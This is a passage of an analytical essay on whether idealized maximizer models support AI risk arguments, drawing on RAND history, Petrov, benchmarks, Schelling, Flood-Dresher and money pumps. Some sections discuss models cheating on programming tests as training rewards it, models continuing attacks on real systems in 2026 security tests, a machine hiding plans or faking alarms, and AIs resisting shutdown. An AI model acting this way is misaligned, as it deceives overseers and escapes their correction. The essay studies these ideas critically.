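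Knowing about a mistake does not prevent it, and Quade admitted that analysts were still making the errors on his list. He also admitted that a busy official might hand part of a decision over to a model. He and Boucher claimed in their preface that systems analysis was more reliable than any alternative. The record therefore supports a narrower charge than the critics usually make: RAND's leading writers on method understood what models leave out, but analysts and officials sometimes ignored them.

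Experienced people could also share an analyst's blind spot. In 1952 RAND compared bombers with missiles without considering which would better survive an attack while on the ground, and nobody it briefed objected. During the Second World War the danger to bombers had come from fighters, guns and missiles, and both analysts and airmen were still thinking about those threats. Deferring to experienced people would not have helped, because their experience had led them to the same mistake. RAND's study of bomber bases did much to correct it.

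### The Delphi method

RAND also looked for better ways to use judgment. The philosopher Olaf Helmer considered expert opinion "an absolute necessity" wherever there was no accepted theory for choosing the best course. Helmer and his colleagues developed the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had first tried in about 1948 on the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters. They wanted to avoid the faults of committees, whose members tend to follow the majority and dislike abandoning opinions they have stated publicly.

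In a Delphi exercise, experts answer a question separately, and the organizers keep their names secret from one another. Suppose that eleven experts estimate the cost of a programme in millions of dollars:

10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 90, 200

The median is 50, and the middle half of the range runs from 30 to 70. In the second round, the experts see these figures and may change their answers. Anyone still outside the middle range has to give a reason. The organizers circulate the reasons in the third round, and anyone who remains outside the new middle range explains why the arguments were unconvincing. After a fourth round, the median becomes the group's answer.

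Suppose the expert who answered 200 has noticed that everyone else forgot the cost of fuel. If she explains this, the others can raise their estimates. But if she is short of time, she may lower her answer to 70 so that she doesn't have to write an explanation. The experts would then seem closer to agreement, but the median would still be 50, which is too low. Quade recognized this danger and did not know how much of the usual agreement came from resolving disputes and how much came from making people with unusual opinions do extra work. By 1968 RAND had not yet tried Delphi in a major systems study.

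Delphi combines experts' answers into a number by a fixed procedure, and a critic could reply that this is just what Cold War rationality did to everything else. But the answers themselves come from the experts' judgment. The expert in the example thought of fuel without following a rule that said to consider it.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at a command post near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had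 not confirmed the launches. The alarm was false, and the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

An officer who followed the rule "report any warning that the system rates as reliable" would have reported an attack. Petrov's judgment lay in seeing that the number of missiles mattered. But once someone has noticed this, probability theory can use it. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, that 1% of attacks would begin with just five missiles, and that the chance of a false alarm showing five missiles is 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented. The probability that the warning is real is then

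(0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If an analyst forgot that an attack would probably be larger and assumed that any attack would produce this warning, the answer would be about 9%. The formula is valid in both cases, but somebody has to choose the inputs.

Petrov's decision is good evidence against leaving such decisions to a fixed rule. It is weaker evidence that people should generally trust their judgment over formal analysis, because people remember the case for turning out well. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and another officer who trusted his instincts might have dismissed a real attack. The episode is also weak evidence about RAND, which did not write Soviet procedures.

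Nobody has a career's experience of machines more capable than people, so critics who want writers on AI risk to defer to experience cannot point to anyone in Nelson's position. The AI risk argument is a considered opinion in Kahn and Mann's sense. Its supporters set out premises that others can examine, but they have not confirmed the conclusion by experiment. Kahn and Mann's warning about planning for an unfamiliar future therefore applies equally to people who are certain of catastrophe and to people who are certain that there is nothing to fear.

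### Recht's argument about measurement

The AI risk argument is made mostly in words, so its supporters are not deferring to a calculation as a careless official might have deferred to one of RAND's. The charge is more plausible against people who conclude from test scores that machines will soon decide everything better than humans. Ben Recht criticizes this inference in *The Irrational Decision*, and Farrell sets out the reasoning in Programmable Mutter.

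Recht starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that statistical predictions could be more accurate than clinicians' judgments. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will return within a month. It has thousands of records of similar patients, and everyone agrees on what counts as returning. A formula that weighs the same few facts the same way every time may well do better than a doctor's impression. Recht stresses that this depends on a clear outcome, good data and comparable past cases. Meehl's result doesn't show that formulas are better where these are missing.

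The same conditions allow researchers to compare AI systems in a contest. They usually choose a set of examples, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and a task with a simple score, such as telling the two apart. They often keep some examples secret so that a system cannot do well just by memorizing the answers.

A score also gives engineers something to optimize. Recht argues that once people can measure what makes a human better at a task, engineers can build a machine that outperforms the human. The tasks in a typical benchmark are therefore ones at which machines can learn to win. Benchmarks seldom include work with no agreed score, so even a long series of machine victories is little evidence of how well machines do that work.

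Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, researchers can easily score 300 of them, and machines beat people at 270 of those. A benchmark drawn from the 300 will show machines ahead on 90% of its tasks. If machines also win at 35 of the other 700, they are ahead on only about 30% of all tasks. If they win at 630 of the other 700, they are ahead on 90%. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, so researchers can't use it to tell which is true.

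Even when a task can be scored perfectly, someone has to choose what to count. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a review of the book, mentions a search for the cheapest adequate diet for Americans during the Great Depression. The resulting diet cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. The arithmetic was fine, but it did not take taste into account.

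Recht's argument has gaps. Kun (2026), a programmer who also reviewed the book, objects that a clear score does not always lead to a solution. Compilers, which turn source code into computer instructions, have measurable goals such as speed and low memory use, but engineers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because a full search for the best result would take too long. Kun also complains that Recht never explains what the other ways of knowing are. Farrell concedes that nobody can reliably tell in advance which problems machine learning will solve, so the argument cannot be used to identify work that will always need people.

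Recht's argument weakens the general claim that machines make better decisions than people, as well as any forecast of superintelligence that only extrapolates benchmark scores. It does not affect the first three premises of the AI risk argument, which concern a machine's aims. It could weaken premise 4, that the more capable agent prevails, if defeating humanity required skills that nobody can score, such as keeping the loyalty of allies. But other relevant skills have clear outcomes. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so by Recht's reasoning machines should become good at breaking in.

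### What models could do in 2026

People use judgment to play chess, but programmers who tried to build a champion by copying human experts failed. As Kun recounts, the successful programs searched through enormous numbers of moves and learned by playing against themselves. A machine can therefore beat people at a task without having the judgment they need for it. In mathematics, choosing a promising approach to a proof also takes judgment, but a computer can check the finished proof. According to AI Frontiers, developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can verify.

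Strategy games also have a clear winner. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. All this progress fits Recht's argument, but it also shows that work can seem to need human judgment until someone finds another way to do it.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran a harder test by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. In October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged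 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on another six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from benchmark scores. As Recht would predict, the index did not reflect this 17-point difference in the quality of the work.

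Many of the failures look like poor judgment. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) finds early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research either.

But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. And if Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in about a month. Developers can also train models on a detailed grading scheme for such work, so measuring the gap may help to close it. The results are poor evidence for a permanent limit, though they do show that benchmarks overstate what models can do now.

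Low scores can also mislead. The best model scores just 12% on Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026), a benchmark that covers law, finance, chip design and eight other fields. The designers wanted the test to challenge the strongest models, so the score reflects their choice of tasks as well as any general weakness.

A model that cannot plan a good research project would probably have trouble planning a campaign against humanity. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2026, but premise 4 concerns more capable ones. A skilled machine with poor judgment can also still be dangerous. In several security tests in 2026, models continued their tasks despite signs that they were attacking real systems.

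### Understanding a norm and being moved by it

Readers of the paperclip story often object that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would see that its goal was absurd. This is a good objection when the goal depends on a false belief, because a more intelligent machine should be better at discovering false beliefs. If an AI makes paperclips because it believes that people need them, it should stop when it learns that they have enough. But the machine in the story wants paperclips for their own sake. It could learn everything about paperclips and people, including that people consider its goal absurd, without finding any mistake in its beliefs.

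The usual answer to the objection is that someone can understand a norm without being moved by it. A historian of the Inquisition may be able to predict exactly which opinions an inquisitor would have punished, without wanting to punish anyone. A con artist has to understand trust well to abuse it. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for this view in the eighteenth century. He held that reason tells people what is true and how to get what they want, but cannot by itself make them want anything.

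Petrov worked out that the warning was probably false, and he did not want to help start a nuclear war by mistake. A machine might be far better than Petrov at recognizing a false alarm and still have no objection to nuclear war. It could use the same skill to create a false alarm that the officer on duty would believe.

Some philosophers disagree with Hume and hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motive to avoid it. If they are right, a machine that sincerely judged its own plan to be wrong would have some motive to give it up. But a dangerous machine could predict what people judge to be wrong, as the historian does, and hide its plans accordingly, without judging them wrong itself.

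A more practical version of the objection is that no agent could carry out a long and complicated plan without judgment, because it would have to notice which facts mattered, abandon failing methods and recognize when a rule did not fit the case. This is probably true, and it is a reason to doubt that a rigid machine could defeat humanity. But these are judgments about means, and an agent can make them well without questioning its goal, just as a general can show good judgment in fighting an unjust war without asking whether to fight it.

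The distinction between understanding and caring therefore supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but neither the distinction nor the thesis is a reason to expect a bad goal. How often a machine will understand without caring depends on how engineers build it, and the critics have a better argument on that point.

### Norms learned from human text

Language models are first trained on human writing, which contains norms as well as facts. The people in it know that lying is wrong, and they also hesitate to lie, apologize for it and get angry when others do it. A model that learns to continue such writing picks up the knowledge and also learns to imitate the behaviour.

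AI Frontiers uses this point against the older arguments for AI risk. Those arguments, in its account, treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would let humans survive. If a model gets its intelligence mainly by imitating humans, its goals should be roughly human too, and so far from random. That weakens premise 2, the claim that the machine's aim will differ from human aims.

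Even human-like aims can be dangerous. People compete for scarce resources, and the results range from petty crime to world war. AI Frontiers predicts that AIs and humans will compete in the same way, and proposes giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from cooperation. This proposal faces the same trust problem as Goldstein's bargains.

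A second limit is that developers no longer train models by imitation alone. After a reasoning model has learned from human text, they reward it for correct answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies that people often found strange. AI Frontiers warns that a model's goals may drift from human ones during this stage.

A simplified example shows how that could happen. Suppose that a model has learned from human writing to cheat on a programming task in only 1% of attempts. Cheating always passes the automatic test, while honest attempts pass half the time. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of cheating double every round. After *n* rounds they are

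2^*n* / 99

The model would cheat in about 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. It could still explain why people disapprove of cheating.

Now suppose the test catches three-quarters of the cheating and fails it. Cheating then passes only 25% of the time, so its odds halve every round and the norm grows stronger. Whether further training preserves the norms in human text therefore depends partly on how often the graders miss a violation. This rate is hardest to measure for work with no simple score, where the graders have to use judgment.

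## Idealization, limiting case and prediction

A simple calculation can show how training might strengthen a habit of cheating, even though it does not predict what any real model will do. Defenders of the optimizer model say the perfect maximizer is useful in the same way. Since nobody expects engineers to build one, they do not consider its impossibility an objection. Whether this answers the critics depends on what the defenders use the maximizer for, because a false description can be harmless for one purpose and badly misleading for another.

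### Four uses of a model

Suppose that a physicist describes a falling object by the formula

*v* = *g* × *t*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time since its release, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. She could be using the formula in any of four ways:

- As a prediction, it is a claim about what will happen. If the object is moving at only 5 metres per second after one second, the claim was false.
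- As an approximation, it is an inexact description of the object. She knows that air slows the fall a little, and she accepts an error of a certain size.
- As an idealization, it is a deliberately false description of the object, and an exact description of a simpler one that falls in a vacuum. She studies the simpler object because she thinks it keeps what matters.
- As a limiting case, it is what the object's speed would become if the air grew thinner until none was left.

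The philosopher of science Norton (2012) uses this example in *Approximation and Idealization* to explain that only an idealization introduces a second system, real or imaginary. Some of the second system's properties may not match those of the first. A clay brick is a good substitute for a wooden block in a study of how blocks stack, but not in a study of how they float.

A match can also hold over one range and fail over another. If air resistance grows in proportion to speed, the object's real speed is

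*v* = (*g* / *k*) × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

where *k* measures the resistance. If *k* is 0.1 per second, the object is moving at 9.3 metres per second after one second, close to the 9.8 that the simple formula gives. After 30 seconds it is moving at about 93 metres per second, and the simple formula gives 294. The real object never reaches 98 metres per second, however long it falls, while an object in a vacuum keeps accelerating. Someone who had tested the simple formula only over the first second would have had little warning of this.

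Writers on AI risk use the maximizer in more than one of these ways. Omohundro treats full rationality as the limit of a series of better and better machines. The paperclip maximizer is an idealization. But premise 1 of the AI risk argument, that a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximizing something, is a prediction. The reply that the maximizer was never a forecast therefore defends the paperclip story but not premise 1.

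### Friedman's billiard players

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of false assumptions in a 1953 essay. He held that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic as long as the theory correctly predicts what it is meant to explain. In one example, reproduced on the economics site Evonomics, expert billiard players play as if they knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could do the calculations instantly. They don't do these calculations, but they would not be experts if they couldn't somehow reach much the same result.

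Defenders of premise 1 can argue in the same way that a capable AI need not calculate any expected utilities, but would not be so capable unless its choices were roughly those a maximizer would make. The billiard players show the limits of this argument. People who have watched experts play thousands of shots have good reason to expect the next one to be close to what the formulas recommend, but they have learned nothing about whether the player will refuse to leave when the hall closes. Similarly, if an AI writes programs as if it were maximizing the number of tests they pass, that is evidence about how it will write the next program, but much weaker evidence about whether it will resist being switched off.

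Friedman excuses false assumptions only because they lead to true predictions, so defenders of the optimizer model can't use his defence and also say that the model isn't meant to predict anything. If they choose Friedman's defence, they need a record of successful predictions, and nobody has one for machines far more capable than people.

### When a limit misleads

A defender might say instead that the maximizer is a limiting case that AI systems will come to resemble as they improve. This assumes that systems close to a limit behave much like the limit itself. Norton shows that the assumption can fail even in elementary geometry.

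Inserting a cylinder of radius 1 and length *a* into the middle of a ball of radius 1 produces a capsule with surface area 2π*a* + 4π and volume π*a* + 4π/3. As *a* grows, the ratio of surface to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it closely approximates the ratio for long capsules.

Now stretch the ball evenly in one direction, so that it becomes an ellipsoid, a shape like a very long rugby ball. If *a* is half its length, its volume is 4π*a*/3 and its surface area gets closer and closer to π²*a*. The ratio therefore approaches

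π²*a* / (4π*a*/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36

The shape that the ellipsoid approaches is the same infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

| | Ratio when *a* = 10 | Ratio when *a* = 100 | Value the ratio approaches | Ratio of the infinite cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capsule** | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ellipsoid** | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2 |

The difference comes from the ends of the two shapes. The capsule's rounded caps stay the same size as the cylinder between them grows, so they make up less and less of its surface and volume. The ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, and the taper stretches with it. However long it becomes, it has about 18% more surface for its volume than the infinite cylinder.

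A machine's departures from perfect maximization could be of either kind. If an AI sometimes miscalculates, but each new version does so less often, the errors are like the capsule's caps, and the ideal becomes a better guide as the machine improves. Suppose instead that engineers train an AI to accept correction, and that whatever makes it better at other tasks also makes it better at accepting correction. A more capable version would then be no closer to resisting shutdown.

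A limiting system can also behave much more strangely than any system near it. Norton describes a row of weights joined by springs. A finite row conserves energy, so weights at rest stay at rest until something disturbs them. In an infinite row, the equations allow the weights to start moving spontaneously. It would be a mistake to predict the same of a finite row, however long.

### Chess with unlimited computing power

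Yudkowsky has a stronger defence, which does not require real machines to resemble the ideal. His method, which he calls "unbounded analysis", is to work out how a program would behave with as much computing power as it needed, even if no physical computer could supply it. The purpose is to find out whether anyone understands the problem the program is supposed to solve.

His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must contain a hidden person. Poe also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but a chess position does not determine the opponent's next move.

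The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1950 that a chess program could examine every legal move and every sequence of replies to the end of the game, then choose a move leading to the best result it could force, a possibility Poe had missed. The search would be finite because a game ends in a draw if 50 moves go by without a capture or a pawn move.

No computer could finish this search. If each position allowed 30 moves, looking only ten moves ahead would mean examining 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. Shannon therefore considered shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and then counting the pieces on each side. Programmers needed several more ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Yudkowsky's lesson is that people who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power do not understand what the work consists of, and that those who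 can solve it only that way may still be 47 years from a practical solution.

Yudkowsky thinks that AI safety is still in Poe's position, because nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer. Theorists can describe some dangerous ones, however, such as the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a complete mathematical specification of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximize its reward. AIXI gave researchers their first chance to say exactly how such an agent's aims would differ from human ones. It also showed them something they didn't understand. AIXI is outside the world it acts on and connected to it only by its senses and actions, whereas a real machine is part of the world and could damage its own hardware. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a solution for an agent of that kind, even with unlimited computing power.

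Yudkowsky concedes that the method's results may not carry over to realistic systems, and that errors are more likely to go unnoticed because nobody can run the programs. He adds that a theorist may simplify away the thing that was confusing. For example, an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals could check the design by simulating the successor exactly. But it would have to be larger than the successor to do that, so it could never approve one as powerful as itself. Other theorists give the confusing part a symbol and carry on, like a programmer who writes "the ideal goodness of this move" without knowing how to calculate it. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign.

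Using the ideal to forecast behaviour is a separate mistake from failing to find out what one doesn't understand. In a losing position, Shannon's exhaustive program would calculate that every move loses against perfect play, and would have no basis for choosing among them. A program that counts pieces would still protect its queen. Anyone who used the exhaustive program to forecast how practical programs would play in a lost position would therefore have been wrong. But they would have been right to expect practical programs to win more and more often, because programmers were trying to make them better at winning.

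Unbounded analysis directly supports the worrying conclusion that nobody knows how to specify a goal that a perfect maximizer could safely pursue. If people can't do this with unlimited computing power, they can't do it with less. But an AI that doesn't maximize anything over the long term doesn't need a goal that would be safe to maximize. Whether real AIs will need one depends on premise 1, and unbounded analysis can't establish that kind of prediction.

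### The strategists' version

The nuclear strategists had defended their ideal in much the same way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) studies opponents who consciously calculate their advantages according to an explicit and consistent set of values. He warns that the results might be a good approximation of reality or a caricature. He makes the assumption because it is "a productive one" for developing theory, and leaves its fit with real behaviour to be judged later. He thinks readers can avoid the worst effects of a biased theory by treating his results as a "bench mark".

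The assumption of rationality helped Schelling make discoveries. He noticed, for example, that being able to prove what you have done can be a disadvantage, although common sense suggests otherwise. A secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted. Nobody can tell whether they have given in to a threat, so threatening them is pointless. This explanation doesn't require voters to be perfectly rational.

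The political scientist Philip Green thought that the strategists were less modest in practice. In his 1964 article *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, which preceded his book *Deadly Logic* (1966), he complains that most of them present their use of game theory as merely academic examples, yet the examples always favour the nuclear deterrence policies they already support. He observes that Schelling's work moves steadily from theory to policy, and quotes Schelling's statement that the two had never been separate in his thinking. In Green's view, these theorists went beyond offering examples, so the modest defence does not protect them.

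Schelling wanted experiments to test how people behave. He argued that an analyst could not deduce from mathematics alone which hints two people would recognize, any more than prove that a joke must be funny. In one of his experiments, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles, and received the money only if their divisions matched. They often matched because an equal split was the obvious choice. Schelling thought that enemies might recognize the limits of a war in the same way.

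Green admired these experiments for showing where formal game theory went wrong, but he doubted that they were much of a guide to the Cold War. The stakes were tiny or imaginary, and the participants came from the same culture and felt no hostility to each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch created something like real hostility in similar experiments, his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's. Schelling had accepted that later evidence could test his assumption, but he collected that evidence under conditions that made agreement easy.

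Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, notes that leading game theorists, including Rapoport and Morgenstern, objected when strategic analysts took up their subject. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport compared strategy to a game of chess. A player who came to see the pieces as living beings, with more in common with one another than with the players, would lose all interest in who won. Rapoport objected that the model excluded a consideration that could change a decision maker's mind about whether to play at all. If so, the model left out something that mattered, and calling it an idealization did not justify the omission.

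In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull dismisses some attacks on the strategists as too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but accepts that others raise important issues. Bull did not believe that states ordinarily act rationally, so he could take the strategists' work seriously without supposing that their ideal actor resembled any government.

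A later defence weakens the assumption itself. E-International Relations' *Strategic Theory* counts actors as rational if they weigh costs and benefits and choose the means that seem best to them, even if they are inefficient or their decisions are wrong. This is much easier to believe, but it predicts much less. A government that badly misjudges its enemy is still rational in this sense, so a strategist who assumes only this can't conclude that a well-designed threat will work. The optimizer model has the same difficulty if "maximizing" can describe any behaviour.

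### One hundred rounds at RAND

RAND had begun testing game theory against behaviour ten years before Schelling's book. The mathematician John Nash had just extended the idea of an equilibrium to games in general. In January 1950 two of RAND's mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, ran an experiment to demonstrate that this equilibrium would not necessarily be a good predictor of what people do, as Holt and Roth (2004) recount in *The Nash equilibrium*. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, with player 1's first:

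| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the numbers on a blackboard at RAND and made up the story of the two prisoners to go with them.

Two people played the game 100 times in a row. According to an anecdote on Econlib (2013), one was Armen Alchian, the economist who later warned about the dangers of systems analysis, and the other was a mathematician. Player 1 cooperated 68 times and player 2 cooperated 78 times, so they cooperated in the same round at least 46 times. Player 1 therefore earned at least 33 in total, and player 2 at least 58. If both had always defected, they would have earned 0 and 50.

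According to the players' written comments, player 1 began by expecting both of them to defect, while player 2 saw the value of cooperating and tried it first. After about ten rounds both were mostly cooperating, but player 1 resented earning less and defected regularly. Player 2 punished him in the following round and wrote that he was "a shady character". Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Player 1 defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

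Nash objected that this did not test his theory. He argued that the players were playing one long game rather than 100 separate ones, since each could reward or punish the other's earlier moves. He suggested removing this interaction by rotating the opponents and hiding everyone's choices until the end.

His objection was fair in one important respect, since the equilibrium of a single round does not predict how players will act if they expect to meet again. He also described a test whose result could have counted against him. Later experiments give him some support. According to a letter in Times Higher Education, more than half of people fail to play the equilibrium when they first meet the prisoner's dilemma, but about 90% play it after around ten games. Holt and Roth describe more mixed results, with people quickly learning to play the equilibrium in some games while it remains a poor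 predictor in others.

But treating the experiment as one long game does not fully reconcile the theory with the players' behavior. Neither player can be punished for defecting in round 100, so both should defect. Since nothing in round 99 can then affect round 100, both should defect in round 99 as well, and so on back to round 1. The only equilibrium result is therefore that both players defect in every round, which is not what happened.

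Nash's objection also limits where the theory can be applied. The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other year after year and watched each other's moves. If 100 linked rounds are too unlike a single round to test the theory, then so is an arms race, and strategists can't apply the theory to it. Someone who uses the one-round game to recommend a policy, but rejects evidence from repeated games because the rounds were linked, is protecting the model from evidence against it.

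Others at RAND took the evidence as a reason to change the theory or abandon it. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, reports six experiments and analyses. It suggests changes to the theory, including a rule that bargainers split the difference. Further experiments in 1952, with more players, disillusioned the mathematician John Milnor. He lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction, according to a biography of Nash quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015).

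Holt and Roth argue that the equilibrium is useful even when people don't play it, because it shows where individual incentives work against cooperation. In the 1950 game, cooperation collapsed in the last two rounds, when the threat of punishment ran out. Used this way, the equilibrium resembles Shannon's exhaustive search, which identified a difficulty but didn't predict how anyone would deal with it.

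The same standard applies when a defender of the optimizer model hears that some current AI does not behave like a maximizer. The defender can fairly reply that the AI is not yet capable enough, provided they say roughly how capable it would have to be. If the reply stays the same however capable AIs become, no result could count against the model.

### How close is close enough

The 1950 game also shows that being close to the ideal in one sense does not guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect from then on". They cooperate for all 100 rounds and earn 50 and 100. Against an opponent who follows this rule, a player does best by defecting only in the last round, which would raise player 1's total from 50 to 50.5, or player 2's from 100 to 101. Both are therefore within 1% of the best they could do. Yet they behave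 differently from perfect optimizers in every round, and each earns 50 more than a perfect optimizer would.

Holt and Roth describe a related effect when people choose with a little randomness. In some games, one player's errors change what is best for the other, whose response changes what is best for the first. These effects can build on each other until most choices lie at the opposite end of the range from the equilibrium, rather than scattered around it.

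Bostrom's machine designed to make exactly 32 paperclips can be tested for the same weakness. It checks its work forever because he explicitly assumes that checking has no downside. Suppose instead that each check has a downside equal to a trillionth of the value of success, that the machine starts with a 1% probability of having failed, and that every check removes nine-tenths of the remaining probability. The tenth check is worth 9 trillionths of the value of success and the eleventh only 0.9 trillionths, so the machine stops after ten. If the probability shrinks more slowly, to 1% divided by *n* after *n* checks, the machine stops after about 100,000. Whether that many checks would endanger anyone depends on what each one uses up. The claim that the machine will never stop is true only in the limiting case where checking has no downside.

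A defender therefore has to say what "close to the ideal" means, and no single scale measures it. As Schelling pointed out, people can depart from rationality in many directions. A decision-maker may have inconsistent values, calculate wrongly, fail to receive a message, or be a committee whose members want different things. He mentioned Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor as possible examples of different failings. An AI that calculates almost perfectly but whose aims change with its instructions is close to a maximizer in its calculation and far from one in the consistency of its aims.

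The optimizer model can support a warning about real machines only if its conclusions hold for systems near the ideal. Its defenders need to identify the imperfections that real AIs are likely to have, and show that a machine with those imperfections to a realistic degree would still gather resources and resist shutdown. Some researchers have tried to prove theorems of this kind. Without such an argument, the perfect maximizer may be as poor a guide to advanced AI as the infinite cylinder is to a long ellipsoid.

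## Whether the conclusions survive when the maximizer is made imperfect

A conclusion about perfect maximizers applies to real machines only if it still holds for machines with realistic imperfections. The AI risk argument has two claims that must meet this condition. The first, Omohundro's defence of premise 1, is that AI will come closer to perfect maximization as it grows more capable. The second, premise 3, is that agents with almost any aim will seek resources and resist shutdown. The second claim holds up better than the first for imperfect machines, but only in a narrower form than the argument needs.

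### Money pumps

The coherence argument for premise 1 relies on examples called money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader 1 to swap A for C, then 1 to swap C for B, and then 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is 3 poorer, and after 100 such cycles it has lost 300.

An expected-utility maximizer with a fixed utility for each of A, B and C can't be money-pumped through cyclic preferences, because no scale can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The coherence argument is meant to establish the converse, that an agent that avoids such losses is an expected-utility maximizer. This requires a money pump against every violation of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

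In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a way to force a certain loss on an agent for violating the condition that some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a middling one. An agent violates this condition if it refuses to accept any risk of the worst outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid that risk, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. That may be a poor bargain, but the penny buys a lower risk, so the agent has not suffered a certain loss.

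The condition that an agent can compare any two options is also disputed. The agent described earlier has no preference between two options when one scores higher for knowledge and the other for safety. If it holds an option that scores 3.1 for knowledge and 1 for safety, it has no preference between that and an option that scores 1 for knowledge and 3 for safety, so it may trade. For the same reason, it may then trade the second option for one that scores 3 for knowledge and 1 for safety. It would then have less knowledge than it started with and the same safety.

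The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that such an agent can protect itself without learning to compare everything. It needs only a rule against choosing any option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule the agent can still make the first exchange but must refuse the second. It avoids the certain loss and still has no preference between its original option and the one it now holds. Sami Petersen has formalized a rule of this kind.

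The rule works only if the agent remembers what it has turned down. If someone erases its memory between the two offers, the trap works again. After the first exchange, the agent also behaves as if it preferred its new option to the last one on offer. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for complete preferences may succeed when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he does not develop the point. Thornley and Petersen's reply matters for AI safety because a machine that can't compare carrying on with shutting down would have no reason to give anything up to secure either.

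### Whether exploitation pushes AI towards the ideal

Even if every violation exposed an agent to a money pump, developers would still need a reason to remove the violations. The usual argument is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, and an agent people can exploit is not competent. Bales doubts that the pressure to make AI competent is strong enough to produce a maximizer.

He starts with company boards, which face severe competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences form the same circle as those of the agent who lost 3 per cycle. Companies with such boards survive, so either the flaw does them little harm or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it.

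Someone can exploit the flaw only if they know about it, want to use it, and have the right things to trade. Suppose an AI has one circular preference, exploiting it would cost the AI 3, and the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is 0.003 a year, so a repair that costs 1 would take more than 300 years to save more than it cost. People who take advantage of others also seldom use money pumps. They lie, make threats, or know more about the stock market than their victims do, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. A developer might do better to put the same effort into teaching the AI about finance.

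An AI that designs its own successor, the case Omohundro had in mind, has a further reason not to fix the flaw. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can break the circle only by giving the successor a preference the AI itself doesn't have. For instance, a successor that prefers A to C would pay to exchange C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse.

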